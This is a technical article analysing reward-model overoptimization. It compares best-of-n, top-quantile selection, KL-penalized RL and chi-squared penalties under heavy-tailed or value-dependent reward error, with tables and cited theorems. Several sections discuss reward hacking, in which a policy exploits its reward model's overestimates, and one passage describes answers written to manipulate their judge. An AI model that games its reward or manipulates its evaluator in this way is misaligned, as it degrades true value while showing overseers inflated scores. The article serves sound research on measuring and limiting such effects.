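In the example, V is 0 or 1 with even odds and the error has standard deviation √3. At 3.62 nats, best-of-n uses 100 draws and top-quantile selection keeps the top 2.7%. The KL-optimal policy doesn't exist for an unbounded Student-t error, so errors in the last row are capped at 10,000.

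| Error | KL-optimal policy | Best-of-100 | Top 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Laplace | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The ranking of the methods already changes under Laplace error. Best-of-100 and top-quantile selection have reached the plateau, but the KL-optimal policy approaches it only as its KL divergence grows without limit. Under Student-t error, the KL-optimal policy's mean true value is 0.5006, barely above the base model's 0.5.

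KL-penalized reinforcement learning has a mean proxy reward of about 1,500 because about 13% of its answers have the largest possible error. The other two methods have means below 10. Someone who compared the three methods by proxy reward at equal KL divergence would therefore choose the one with almost no true gain.

The result depends heavily on the size of the largest error. At the same 3.62 nats, the KL-optimal policy has the following mean true values:

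| Largest error | Mean true value of the KL-optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.501 |

Changing the size of the largest error doesn't change the top 2.7% used in top-quantile selection, and it barely affects best-of-100. It has a much larger effect on the KL-optimal policy, which matches top-quantile selection when the largest error is 10 but loses most of its advantage over the base model when the largest error is 100.

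The reversal in the table holds at KL limits of a few nats, but not at every limit. About one answer in 10¹² has an error of 10,000 or more, so a policy that returned only such answers would be about 27.5 nats from the base model. When the limit is well below 27.5 nats, the KL-optimal policy can always raise its proxy reward by returning these answers more often. Once nearly every answer has the largest error, the policy can use further KL divergence only to increase true value.

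It also requires errors that are large relative to their rarity. The best token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in their search did not meet this condition. They note that keeping only answers above a score threshold would gain far more proxy reward at the same KL divergence.

### Top-quantile selection against best-of-n

The difference between the two rank-based methods is much smaller and doesn't always favour the same one. This table continues the Student-t example.

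| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | Top fraction with the same KL | Its mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 16% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.66 | 2.7% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.58 | 0.27% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.54 | 0.027% | 0.55 |

At 0.64 nats, best-of-n is ahead, as in the normal case, because true value still rises with score over most of the ranking and best-of-4 gives more weight to higher scores. By 1.84 nats, the falling part of the value-by-rank curve matters more, because best-of-16 gives its highest density ratios to the top-scoring answers, which have lower true value on average than those ranked slightly below them.

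The ratio between the two gains approaches a constant far out in the tail. As before, s_n is the error size that one draw in n exceeds.

1. For large n, the top fraction with the same KL divergence is q ≈ e/n.
2. With tail index ν, a fraction e times larger than 1/n has a cutoff e^(1/ν) times lower, so the cutoff is about s_n × e^(−1/ν).
3. The gain of top-quantile selection is therefore about ν × Var(V) × e^(1/ν)/s_n.
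4. The gain of best-of-n, from the formula by Gui and colleagues, is about (ν + 1) × Γ(1 + 1/ν) × Var(V)/s_n.

Dividing the first gain by the second gives

e^(1/ν)/Γ(2 + 1/ν).

For ν = 3, this is 1.17, which agrees with the exact gains at n = 1,000 and n = 10,000. It rises to 1.29 for ν = 1.5 and falls to 1.06 for ν = 10.

Top-quantile selection has this advantage when the methods are compared at equal KL divergence, but a developer who pays for each generated answer may care more about the number of draws. With an average of 100 draws, the rewind-and-repeat procedure that Beirami and colleagues analysed returns an answer from the top 1%, whose mean true value is 0.64 in the Student-t example. Best-of-100 achieves 0.66. Far out in the tail, best-of-n's gain is Γ(2 + 1/ν) times that of top-quantile selection, or 1.19 times for ν = 3. Since the better method depends on whether KL divergence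 or the number of draws is held equal, neither margin is a strong reason to prefer one method.

### Best-of-n is reinforcement learning on ranks

The gap between best-of-n and KL-penalized RL may look like a difference between selecting answers and training a model. In fact it comes from the reward. With u = F(U) for an answer's rank, the density ratio of best-of-n can be written as

n × u^(n−1) = n × exp((n − 1) × ln u).

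If scores never tie, best-of-n is exactly the KL-optimal policy for the reward ln F(U). Its density relative to the base policy is exp(reward/β)/Z, with reward ln u, u = F(U), β = 1/(n − 1) and Z = 1/n. Drawing more answers has the same effect as lowering β.

The logarithm of the rank has no upper tail. It is zero at the top, −0.01 at the 99th percentile, −0.69 at the median and −4.6 at the first percentile. Nearly all the variation is at low ranks, so this reward penalizes them heavily and distinguishes little between high ranks. With n = 100, an answer with an error of a million gets a density ratio only 2.7 times that of an answer at the 99th percentile. With KL-penalized RL on the raw score, its density ratio would be larger by a factor of e for every β units by which its score is higher.

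If training on ln F(U) reached its optimum at 3.62 nats, the model would have the same mean true value as best-of-100, which is 0.66 in the Student-t example. Training on U would give 0.50. Each policy maximizes its own reward under the same KL limit, so the difference comes entirely from replacing scores with ranks.

In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show that if scores never tie and n is at least 2, best-of-n is optimal for the raw score U only if U equals ln F(U) up to a shift and a change of scale, where F is the cumulative distribution function of U. The scores must then have a maximum b, and the shortfall b − U must follow an exponential distribution. Such scores have a long tail of bad answers and an upper limit on good ones, the opposite of a reward with occasional huge overestimates.

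A language model has finitely many answers, so exact equality is not available in practice. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also analysed d equally likely answers with the log-rank reward and found that the KL divergence between the two policies is about

n/(8(n − 2)d²)

for large d and n of at least 4. With n = 10 and d = 1,000, that is less than a millionth of a nat.

### No score-following policy beats the best cutoff

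Best-of-n is also a mixture of top-quantile selections with a randomly chosen q. The same is true of every policy whose density ratio never falls as the score rises, including the KL-optimal policy. To see this, let w(u) be the policy's density ratio at rank u and build it up from the bottom of the ranking:

1. Start with the lowest value, w(0), which every answer receives. This part of the policy is the base model itself, or top-quantile selection with q = 1, and has probability w(0).
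2. Wherever w rises by an amount Δ at some rank c, every answer above c receives the increase.
3. Top-quantile selection with q = 1 − c gives those answers a ratio of 1/(1 − c). Using it with probability Δ × (1 − c) therefore produces exactly the increase in step 2.
4. The probabilities add up to the average of w over all ranks, which is 1.

In the toy model with answers A to D, the KL-optimal policy at β = 1 has density ratios of 0.13, 0.35, 0.95 and 2.58.

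| Selection | Probability of using it | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| All four answers | 0.128 | 1.00 |
| Top three (B, C, D) | 0.165 | 1.33 |
| Top two (C, D) | 0.299 | 1.50 |
| Top one (D) | 0.407 | 1.00 |

The weighted average is 1.20, which is the KL-optimal policy's mean true value. An average can't exceed its largest term, and here selecting only the top half gives 1.50. In general, the best single cutoff keeps at least as much true value as any policy that favours higher scores. This holds for any error tail and any relation between the error and V, because the argument uses only ranks.

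The best cutoff may be much farther from the base model than the policy it beats, so its win doesn't show that top-quantile selection is better at equal KL divergence. With normal V and X, the KL-optimal policy at 1.84 nats has a proxy gain of 1.92 standard deviations. To match that gain, top-quantile selection has to keep only the top 7% of samples, which takes 2.65 nats. In this example there is no best cutoff, because true value keeps rising as q shrinks.

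Finding the best cutoff also requires some answers of known true value, because the scores alone don't determine it. In the Student-t example, the best cutoff keeps the top 18% of answers and gives a mean true value of 0.74. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, keeping the top 18% would miss much of the possible gain. A developer with the same information could do slightly better by not always favouring higher scores. In the Student-t example, answers that score about 2.3 have a mean true value of 0.76, so a policy that returned only those would beat every cutoff.

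### Why light-tailed theory makes best-of-n look nearly optimal

Several theorems show that best-of-n and the KL-optimal policy are nearly the same, which seems to conflict with the gap between 0.66 and 0.50. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved the best-known one in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They wanted to explain why best-of-n often gains more proxy reward per nat than trained models do in practice, even though, by definition, no policy can gain more proxy reward than the KL-optimal policy at the same KL divergence.

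One study compared best-of-n with KL-limited reinforcement learning in a simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution. The reward is the sum of bounded per-token rewards. If the KL limit is δ nats per token and best-of-n uses n = exp(mδ) draws, the KL divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero as m grows, and so does the difference in their mean reward per token.

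The proof is based on how often each token appears in an answer. Taking exp(mδ) draws yields roughly the token frequencies within δ nats per token of the base model. The highest-scoring answer has the best frequencies in that range, which are also the ones the KL-optimal policy produces. The proof then shows that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its mean reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the KL-optimal policy is at most ε/β.

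Best-of-n can come close to the optimal policy well before the limit. In an example from Yang and colleagues with three possible tokens, answers ten tokens long and about three draws, the average token frequencies of the two policies were very close. They also tested randomly generated base models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

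Balasundaram and Rameshwar dropped the assumption that tokens are drawn independently, which does not hold for real language models. In their model, each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward is a sum of terms that depend on neighbouring stretches of text. The two policies still converge per token, so dependence between tokens is not why the result fails under heavy-tailed error.

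Heavy-tailed reward error breaks the assumption that the reward per token is bounded. When a reward is the sum of many small contributions, an answer that scores far above the rest must be correspondingly improbable, and exp(KL) draws from the base model would be likely to include the answers that the KL-optimal policy returns. At 3.62 nats, that is 37 draws. In the Student-t example with errors up to 10,000, however, about 13% of the KL-optimal policy's answers are of a kind that the base model produces once in 10¹² draws, so best-of-n almost never samples one.

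When best-of-n and the KL-optimal policy have equal KL divergence from the base model, the divergence of best-of-n from the KL-optimal policy equals the difference in their mean proxy rewards divided by β. At 3.62 nats from the base model, this is 0.49 nats for normal scores and about 3.8 nats for the Student-t example. In the Student-t example, best-of-100 is therefore slightly farther from the KL-optimal policy than from the base model.

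Mroueh gives a bound that doesn't require long answers. If all rewards are between −M and M and n = exp(K), where K is the KL limit, the divergence of best-of-n from the KL-optimal policy is at most

√(2π) × (M/β) × (exp(2M/β) − 1) × exp(−K/2).

The last factor shrinks as the limit rises, but the bound grows exponentially in M/β. In the Student-t example, M is about 10,000 and β is about 390 at 3.62 nats, which makes the bound roughly 10²³ nats. A finite maximum reward satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the bound is useful only if that maximum is at most a few times β.

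For Weibull-type tails, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mean proxy reward of best-of-n at each n. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart that is possible under a KL limit. Their theorem doesn't cover Pareto or Student-t tails, and it limits the proxy reward, not the loss of true value.

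## When does selection end up worse than the base model?

If error and true value are independent, none of the three methods can do worse than the base model. Top-quantile selection never lowers mean true value, and the other two methods are mixtures of top-quantile selections. In that case, heavy-tailed error can at most remove the whole gain. A method can do worse than the base model only if error depends on true value, with large overestimates going mainly to bad answers.

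One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post from Thomas and Kwa's 2023 series, objected that a return to the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that it depends on the starting point, because a developer whose alignment training leaves a model no better than before has failed, and an unselected action by a far more capable model might itself be disastrous. They thought cases where optimization does active harm matter more overall, but left them out because they couldn't find a simple assumption about how error depends on value.

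### When bad answers get noisier scores

Suppose half of the base model's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The reward error is normal with mean zero, but its standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. The reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, but the highest-scoring answers are mostly wrong. At a score of 2, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 2 to 1, but at a score of 5, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 65 to 1.

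The table shows what each method does with these scores. The figures are direct calculations, not published results.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy there | Accuracy drops to 50% or less at | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-optimal policy | β = 3 | 0.54 | β = 1.5 | 0.56 nats |
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.59 | n = 9 | 1.31 nats |
| Top-quantile selection | top 57% | 0.63 | top 16% | 1.84 nats |

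As KL divergence from the base model increases, the KL-optimal policy is the first of the three methods to lose its accuracy gain over the base model, even though the error is light-tailed. At 3.17 nats, all three have similar accuracy, far below the base model's. Best-of-64 is right 16% of the time, the KL-optimal policy 21% and the top 4.2% of answers 24%. As the divergence increases further, the accuracy of all three goes to zero.

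Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n, which they call "scale beats shift". Let V be bounded, and let the error of answers with true value v be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), where σ varies continuously with v. The log-likelihood that such an answer scores s is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s × v/σ(v)² + terms that don't grow with s.

For large s, the first term outweighs the second, and it depends on v only through the spread σ(v). A very high score therefore suggests that the answer comes from the level of V with the noisiest scores, whether that level is good or bad. If a single level has the largest spread, the mean true value of best-of-n approaches that level as n grows. If all levels have the same spread, the first term is the same for every answer, so the second term determines which level is favored, and best-of-n approaches the highest V as before.

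The same thing happens under KL-penalized RL. With normal error, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the probability of true value v by a factor proportional to

exp( v/β + σ(v)²/(2β²) ).

As β falls, the term with β² in the denominator takes over, and the policy also moves toward the noisiest level.

Selection can end up worse than the base model when the error multiplies true value instead of adding to it. If U = V × (1 + Z), where Z is normal with mean zero, the spread of the error is proportional to V's distance from zero. When the worst possible value is farther from zero than the best, best-of-n approaches the worst as n grows. When the two are equally far from zero, their errors have the same spread, and the better answers are favoured because their V is higher. The multiplicative errors in the simulation of 162 settings were all of this second kind, and they never lowered true value.

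Gui and colleagues tested the theorem in 12 further settings, with V uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 and correlations between proxy reward and V from 0.5 to 0.95. In half of the settings, the best answers' errors were about 7.4 times as spread out as the worst answers' errors, and true value was highest at n = 512, the largest n tested. In the other half, the worst answers had the noisier scores. There, at the four lowest correlations, true value peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 and then fell. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94. Since V averages 0 and can't exceed 1.73, best-of-512 was worse in that setting than a random answer, on average.

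A reward model could do well on ordinary measures of quality and still lead to a decline in true value. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 83% of answer pairs correctly, but true value still began to fall as n grew. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, true value had not begun to fall by n = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually approaches the worst value in these cases too.

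Kwa used a related counterexample to show that strict selection can fail to raise true value without limit, even when V has no upper limit and the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of V. These conditions on the error therefore can't replace independence. In the counterexample, V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An answer can then score high either by being extremely good or by being ordinary and overrated, and the second is far more common. About one answer in 800 is overrated enough to score above 6, while one in a billion scores that high on true value alone.

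As the threshold rises, the mean true value of the selected answers approaches 1, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa thought, because among the answers with noisy scores, those near V = 1 need the least error to pass. The example still answers his question, because the gain is limited and is small at realistic thresholds. Answers scoring above 6 have a mean true value of about 0.4, compared with 1.3 if every answer had the same normal error. Removing error from the best answers makes selection worse because they no longer get the overestimates that would put more of them above the threshold. If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, below the base model's mean of 0.

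### Right-or-wrong tasks

When answers are simply right or wrong, no assumption about the error is needed. Let p be the base model's accuracy, and let Λ(s) be the density of right answers' scores at s divided by the density of wrong answers' scores. Bayes' rule gives

odds that an answer scoring s is right = p/(1 − p) × Λ(s).

Best-of-n's final accuracy depends on the limit of Λ as s approaches the top of the score range. If Λ grows without limit, accuracy approaches 1. If Λ approaches 1, as it does when error is independent and heavy-tailed, accuracy returns to p. If Λ approaches 0, accuracy also approaches 0. For any other positive limit, accuracy levels off at a different value.

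Gui and colleagues also describe what determines Λ when the log-densities of scores for right and wrong answers both fall roughly as a power of the score. As n grows, the selected answer tends to come from the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it tends to come from the group with the larger spread, and the average score matters only if the spreads are also equal. For example, if right answers have normal scores and wrong answers have Laplace scores, accuracy approaches zero as n grows, even if right answers score ten points higher on average.

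A heavy tail in the overall score distribution is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that selection will end up worse than the base model, because the tail may come from right answers. Estimating Λ requires correctness labels for some top-scored answers. In the public data that Gui and colleagues examined, wrong answers were overrepresented among the top-scored answers only for some reward models on programming tasks.

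Yano and colleagues reach the same view using extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many draws. After suitable shifting and scaling, this maximum usually follows one of three limiting distributions, depending on whether the original tail is light, falls as a power or ends at a finite value. They apply this to the highest-scored right and wrong answers and find four phases. The table lists the phases and the conditions that produce them when scores are normally distributed.

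| From n = 1 to n = 2 | Limit of accuracy | Typical course | Right answers' normal scores, compared with wrong answers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | Rises throughout | Higher mean, larger spread |
| Falls | 1 | Falls, then recovers | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Rises | 0 | Rises, then falls | Higher mean, smaller spread |
| Falls | 0 | Falls throughout | Lower mean, smaller spread |

How quickly accuracy approaches 1 depends on the tails. For normal scores, let r be the spread of right answers' scores divided by that of wrong answers' scores, with r above 1. In Yano and colleagues' main formula, the failure rate shrinks roughly as n^(−2(r−1)). Their more exact derivation in an appendix gives n^(−(r²−1)), apart from slower-changing factors. The appendix version is the one to use, though the two nearly agree when r is close to 1. At r = 2, the main formula gives n⁻² and the appendix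 version gives n⁻³.

If right and wrong answers have the same maximum score, the failure rate depends on how densely each group's scores cluster near it. Suppose the chance of scoring within a small distance x of the maximum is proportional to x for right answers and to x² for wrong ones. The failure rate then shrinks as 1/n.

To see which phases occur in practice, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems. The collection had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In about 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. Only 1.4% showed the reverse pattern, in which accuracy falls and then recovers.

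Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to n = 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it went from 33% at n = 32 to 39%. Several things could explain why so many cases meet the condition and so few cause trouble:

- **The turning point can be very far away.** Putting the average means and variances that Yano and colleagues report into their formula for n* gives about 22 for one reward model on grade-school mathematics. For another, on harder problems, it gives a number far larger than anyone could draw.
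- **A larger spread need not mean a heavier upper tail.** For many of the reward models, wrong answers' scores were skewed toward low values, so much of the extra spread was at the bottom of the ranking.
- **The scores often weren't normal.** On one set of problems, a normal distribution passed a standard test of fit for wrong answers' scores only 20% to 23% of the time with two of the Skywork models.

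Accuracy did fall sharply on the subset of problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, from 16% at n = 32 to 5% at n = 8,192 with the same Skywork model. Part of this drop arises because the subset was selected for falling accuracy. Their stopping rule, which estimates n* from unlabelled scores, limited the fall to 9%. Over all problems, it reduced the number of draws by 28% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The reduction was between 21% and 32% with three other reward models. The rule is therefore more useful for reducing computation than for raising accuracy, at least when reward hacking affects a minority of problems.

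The formula for n* is also rough when n is small. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the formula gives n* = 1.6, but accuracy peaks at n = 3 and stays above 50% until n = 8.

### Rare answers that do great harm

A wrong answer in these examples lowers true value by at most one unit. True value can fall much further if the answers that the reward model overrates most are also extremely harmful. Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of a research proposal written to manipulate its judge. A good judge's opinion is normally informative about a proposal's quality, but it stops being informative when the proposal is sufficiently manipulative, and the resulting error does not resemble independent noise.

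Limits on the density ratio help here. Write true value as ordinary value minus harm c, where c is never negative. If no answer becomes more than r times as likely, expected harm rises by at most (r − 1) times its mean under the base model, E[c]. Therefore

true gain ≥ gain in ordinary value − (r − 1) × E[c].

The table applies this to the earlier Student-t example, where ordinary value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It assumes harmful answers are too rare to change the gain in ordinary value. The last column gives the largest expected harm the base model can have before selection might do more harm than good.

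| Selection | Gain in ordinary value | Largest density ratio | Highest safe E[c] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 18% | 0.24 | 5.5 | 0.053 |
| Best-of-11 | 0.23 | 11 | 0.023 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.0016 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 0.04 | 10,000 | 0.000004 |

Best-of-11 and selecting from the top 18% have nearly the same gain, but top-quantile selection allows more than twice as much harm in the base model before the result is worse than the base model. Stronger selection reduces the gain and raises the possible harm.

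A KL limit gives no comparable protection, because a policy within 2 nats of the base model can make a one-in-a-billion answer about 114 million times more likely.

The density-ratio limits are useful mainly against harm that is rare and severe. They are almost useless in the example with noisy wrong answers, where half of the base model's answers are already wrong. The bound on best-of-9's error rate is then 9 times one half, or 4.5, but an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The limits are also useless if the base model's expected harm is infinite, as it is when harm has a Pareto-type tail with an index of 1 or below.

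E[c] is also hard to measure. If one answer in a million is harmful, a developer who checked 10,000 answers would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones and might conclude that the base model was harmless. The guarantee would still hold, but the developer wouldn't know how much harm it allowed.

### When true value has the heavier tail

The same theory also has a favourable case, in which V and X are independent and V has a sufficiently heavier tail. The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues then applies with V and X swapped. As the threshold rises, the mean error of the selected answers returns to its base level, and nearly all of a very high score is true value.

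For example, suppose the true value V and the error X have Pareto distributions starting at 1, with tail indices 2 and 4 respectively. About one answer in 10,000 has a true value above 100, but only one in 100 million has an error that large. Among answers scoring above 100, roughly one in 10,000 scores that high mainly because of error, and the mean true value is about 200. Under best-of-n, mean true value roughly doubles each time n quadruples. The error is heavy-tailed here, so someone who checked only its tail would have advised against strong selection.

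Whether this case is realistic depends on the task. The best answer to a factual question is only a little better than a good one, so V can't have much of an upper tail. In a search for new drugs or mathematical proofs, a few results may be worth more than all the others together. But agents trained by reinforcement learning often find exploits with very high scores. A reward model as capable as the policy and constantly updated on the policy's latest answers might keep the resulting errors smaller than the differences in true value.

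Under a KL limit, knowing which tail is heavier isn't enough to predict the outcome. If both tails are heavy, then with only a tiny KL divergence from the base model, one policy can return more answers with enormous true value and another can return more answers with enormous error. If some very harmful answers have errors large enough to give them high proxy rewards, a third policy can return those. All three can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward. Which one a developer would get depends on how V and X vary together and which high-scoring answers training would find.

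Readers of the post raised a similar objection to the independence assumption. One argued that if a developer must already explain why the dependence between error and value is harmless, the advice to check for light tails adds almost nothing. One author agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results to hold under much weaker ones. Kwa's counterexample shows that the favourable result can fail even when the error averages zero and has light tails at every level of V. A weaker assumption would also have to rule out the case where mediocre answers get much larger overestimates than the best ones.

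## Which changes to the methods preserve more true value?

KL-penalized RL fails under heavy-tailed error because its penalty is too small when the policy makes a rare answer vastly more likely. Best-of-n has a different weakness, because n sets both the number of answers to choose from and how strongly the method favours the top score. Researchers have therefore tried penalties that weight large density ratios more heavily, and more cautious ways to choose among the n answers.

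### Penalties on large density ratios

A limit on Rényi divergence of order α is a limit on the mean of w^α over the base model's answers, where w is the density ratio. Zhang and colleagues derived the policy with the highest mean proxy reward under such a limit. The idea is to compare the benefit and the cost of making one answer slightly more likely:

1. The benefit is proportional to the answer's score U.
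2. The extra probability has to come from other answers, which costs the same amount t per unit of probability for every answer.
3. The increase also uses up some of the limit, in proportion to w^(α−1).
4. At the optimum, benefit and cost balance for every answer the policy returns, so U − t is proportional to w^(α−1). Answers that score below t get no probability.

The density ratio is therefore proportional to

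max(U − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

with t chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. With KL divergence, the cost in step 3 is proportional to ln w plus a constant, which gives the exponential weights exp(U/β) instead.

At α = 2, the ratio grows linearly above t. As α falls to 1, the power function approaches the exponential form of the KL-optimal policy. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so every answer above t gets the same ratio, as in top-quantile selection.

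The order-2 penalty is also called a chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared divergence, the mean of (w − 1)² over the base model's answers, equals exp(D₂) − 1. The table applies this penalty to the earlier Student-t example and gives mean true values at equal KL divergence. The values for the chi-squared policy, and other figures below without a named source, are direct calculations.

| KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared-optimal policy | Best-of-n | Top-quantile selection |
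|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 3.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 5.91 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The chi-squared-optimal policy needs no cap on the errors here. At 3.62 nats, its mean true value is far above the KL-optimal policy's 0.50, and its mean proxy reward is about 8.5, compared with 1,500. Changing the penalty from KL to chi-squared yields nearly as much true value as best-of-n, but true value still falls when selection is too strong.

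A weak chi-squared penalty still allows strong selection, but under a strong one the true gain has a simple formula. Suppose the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, and no answer scores more than β below the mean. Then t lies below every score, the density ratio is 1 + (U − mean of U)/β, and

true gain = Cov(U, V)/β.

This requires finite variances, but not independence or a light upper tail. Any positive correlation between proxy reward and true value gives a positive true gain. In the earlier example with noisier scores for wrong answers, a strong enough chi-squared penalty would therefore keep the model better than the base model if the scores had a lower limit.

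### What the bound on proxy reward covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far proxy reward can rise. They assume that scores have a Weibull-type tail with parameter θ and scale b, meaning that the base model's average of exp((|U − mean|/b)^θ) is at most 2. For any policy with Rényi divergence D_α from the base model,

rise in mean proxy reward ≤ b × [2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2],

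where c depends only on α and θ. A fixed limit on D_α therefore rules out the unlimited growth in proxy reward that a KL limit allows. The bound is loose, however. With θ = 1/2 and order 2, it is at least 8.9b even for a policy identical to the base model, whose actual rise is zero.

The theorem limits proxy reward but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value, so a policy can satisfy it while returning worse answers than the base model. As with the original methods, the optimal policy can still do worse than the base model if wrong answers get the largest overestimates.

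Pareto-type tails are outside the theorem, because exp((U/b)^θ) then has an infinite mean for every positive θ. But a standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, covers some of them:

rise in mean proxy reward ≤ (standard deviation of U) × √(exp(D₂) − 1).

Mean proxy reward can rise by at most 2.53 standard deviations at an order-2 divergence of 2 nats. This bound is useful only if the variance is finite, which requires a tail index ν above 2.

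With a heavier tail, an order-2 limit fails in the same way as a KL limit. Suppose P(U > t) = t^(−1.5) for t above 1:

- One answer in 10¹⁸ scores above 10¹².
- A policy that raises this to one in 10¹⁰ increases the mean of w² by 10⁻²⁰/10⁻¹⁸ = 0.01, so its order-2 divergence is about 0.01 nats.
- Answers above the threshold average 3 × 10¹², so mean proxy reward rises by 300.

Higher thresholds give larger rises at the same divergence. The policy at order 4 has a divergence of 10.7 nats, so a limit of a few nats would exclude it.

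In general, a limit of order α bounds the rise if ν is greater than α/(α − 1). Zhang and colleagues' lemma on the optimal policy requires the corresponding moment of the reward to be finite. A tail index of 3 requires an order above 1.5, an index of 1.5 requires an order above 3, and an index of 1.1 requires an order above 11. Choosing the order therefore requires a rough estimate of how heavy the tail is. Only infinite order, which caps the density ratio, works for every error with a finite mean.

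### Learning from preferences with a chi-squared penalty

The limited data behind a reward model provide another argument for the chi-squared penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study training on a fixed set of human preferences between answers from the base model. Such data contain little information about answers the base model rarely gives. The paper measures this problem with a policy's coverage coefficient, which is its mean density ratio over its own answers and equals exp(D₂). A policy that relies on answers the base model very rarely gives has a high coefficient, so evaluating it takes many comparisons.

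Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × ln w as the answer's reward, because that is the relation between reward and density ratio at the KL-optimal policy. The new method adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which changes the relation to

reward = β × (w + ln w) + constant.

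When the density ratio w is large, it is far larger than ln w, so it grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. The change takes one line of code.

With the chi-squared term, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee doing nearly as well as any chosen policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. Methods without a comparable penalty generally need enough data to cover every candidate policy. The guarantee assumes that true rewards are bounded and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in true reward between two answers determines the odds of preferring one. It therefore addresses errors from scarce data and doesn't assume anything about a heavy tail.

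### The same penalty without retraining

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty when the model is in use. Their method, Inference-Time Pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(U − t, 0)/β over the draws equals 1. This estimates the density ratio of the chi-squared-optimal policy.
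3. Accept each answer with a probability proportional to that ratio, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra draw.

Here β controls caution and N controls only the computation. With best-of-n, drawing more answers also makes the selection stricter.

Let η be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the base model's answers, and let C be the coverage coefficient of a good policy that the method should match. Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a shortfall in true value below η√C/4, however much computation it uses. Inference-Time Pessimism with β near η/√C achieves this bound up to a constant factor. Best-of-n has a shortfall of order η^(2/3) in some cases, even with the best n. Reducing η to one-eighth of its value therefore reduces the guaranteed limit on Inference-Time Pessimism's shortfall to one-eighth,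 but reduces the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n only to about a quarter. If n is too large, the shortfall of best-of-n can grow in proportion to η√n.

Neither η nor C is known for a new question, so the developer has to tune β. For a fixed β, extra draws can lower true value, but not below the guaranteed level.

The guarantee assumes that proxy and true rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and N has to grow with that maximum, which is a serious drawback under heavy-tailed error. In the Student-t example with errors up to 10,000, the chi-squared-optimal policy at 3.62 nats has a largest density ratio of about 130,000. Exact rejection sampling therefore takes about 130,000 draws on average, whereas top-quantile selection at the same KL divergence takes 37. The KL-optimal policy would need far more draws still, because its largest ratio grows exponentially with the maximum reward.

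Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 draws. The first figure in each cell is for Inference-Time Pessimism and the second for best-of-n.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
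|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

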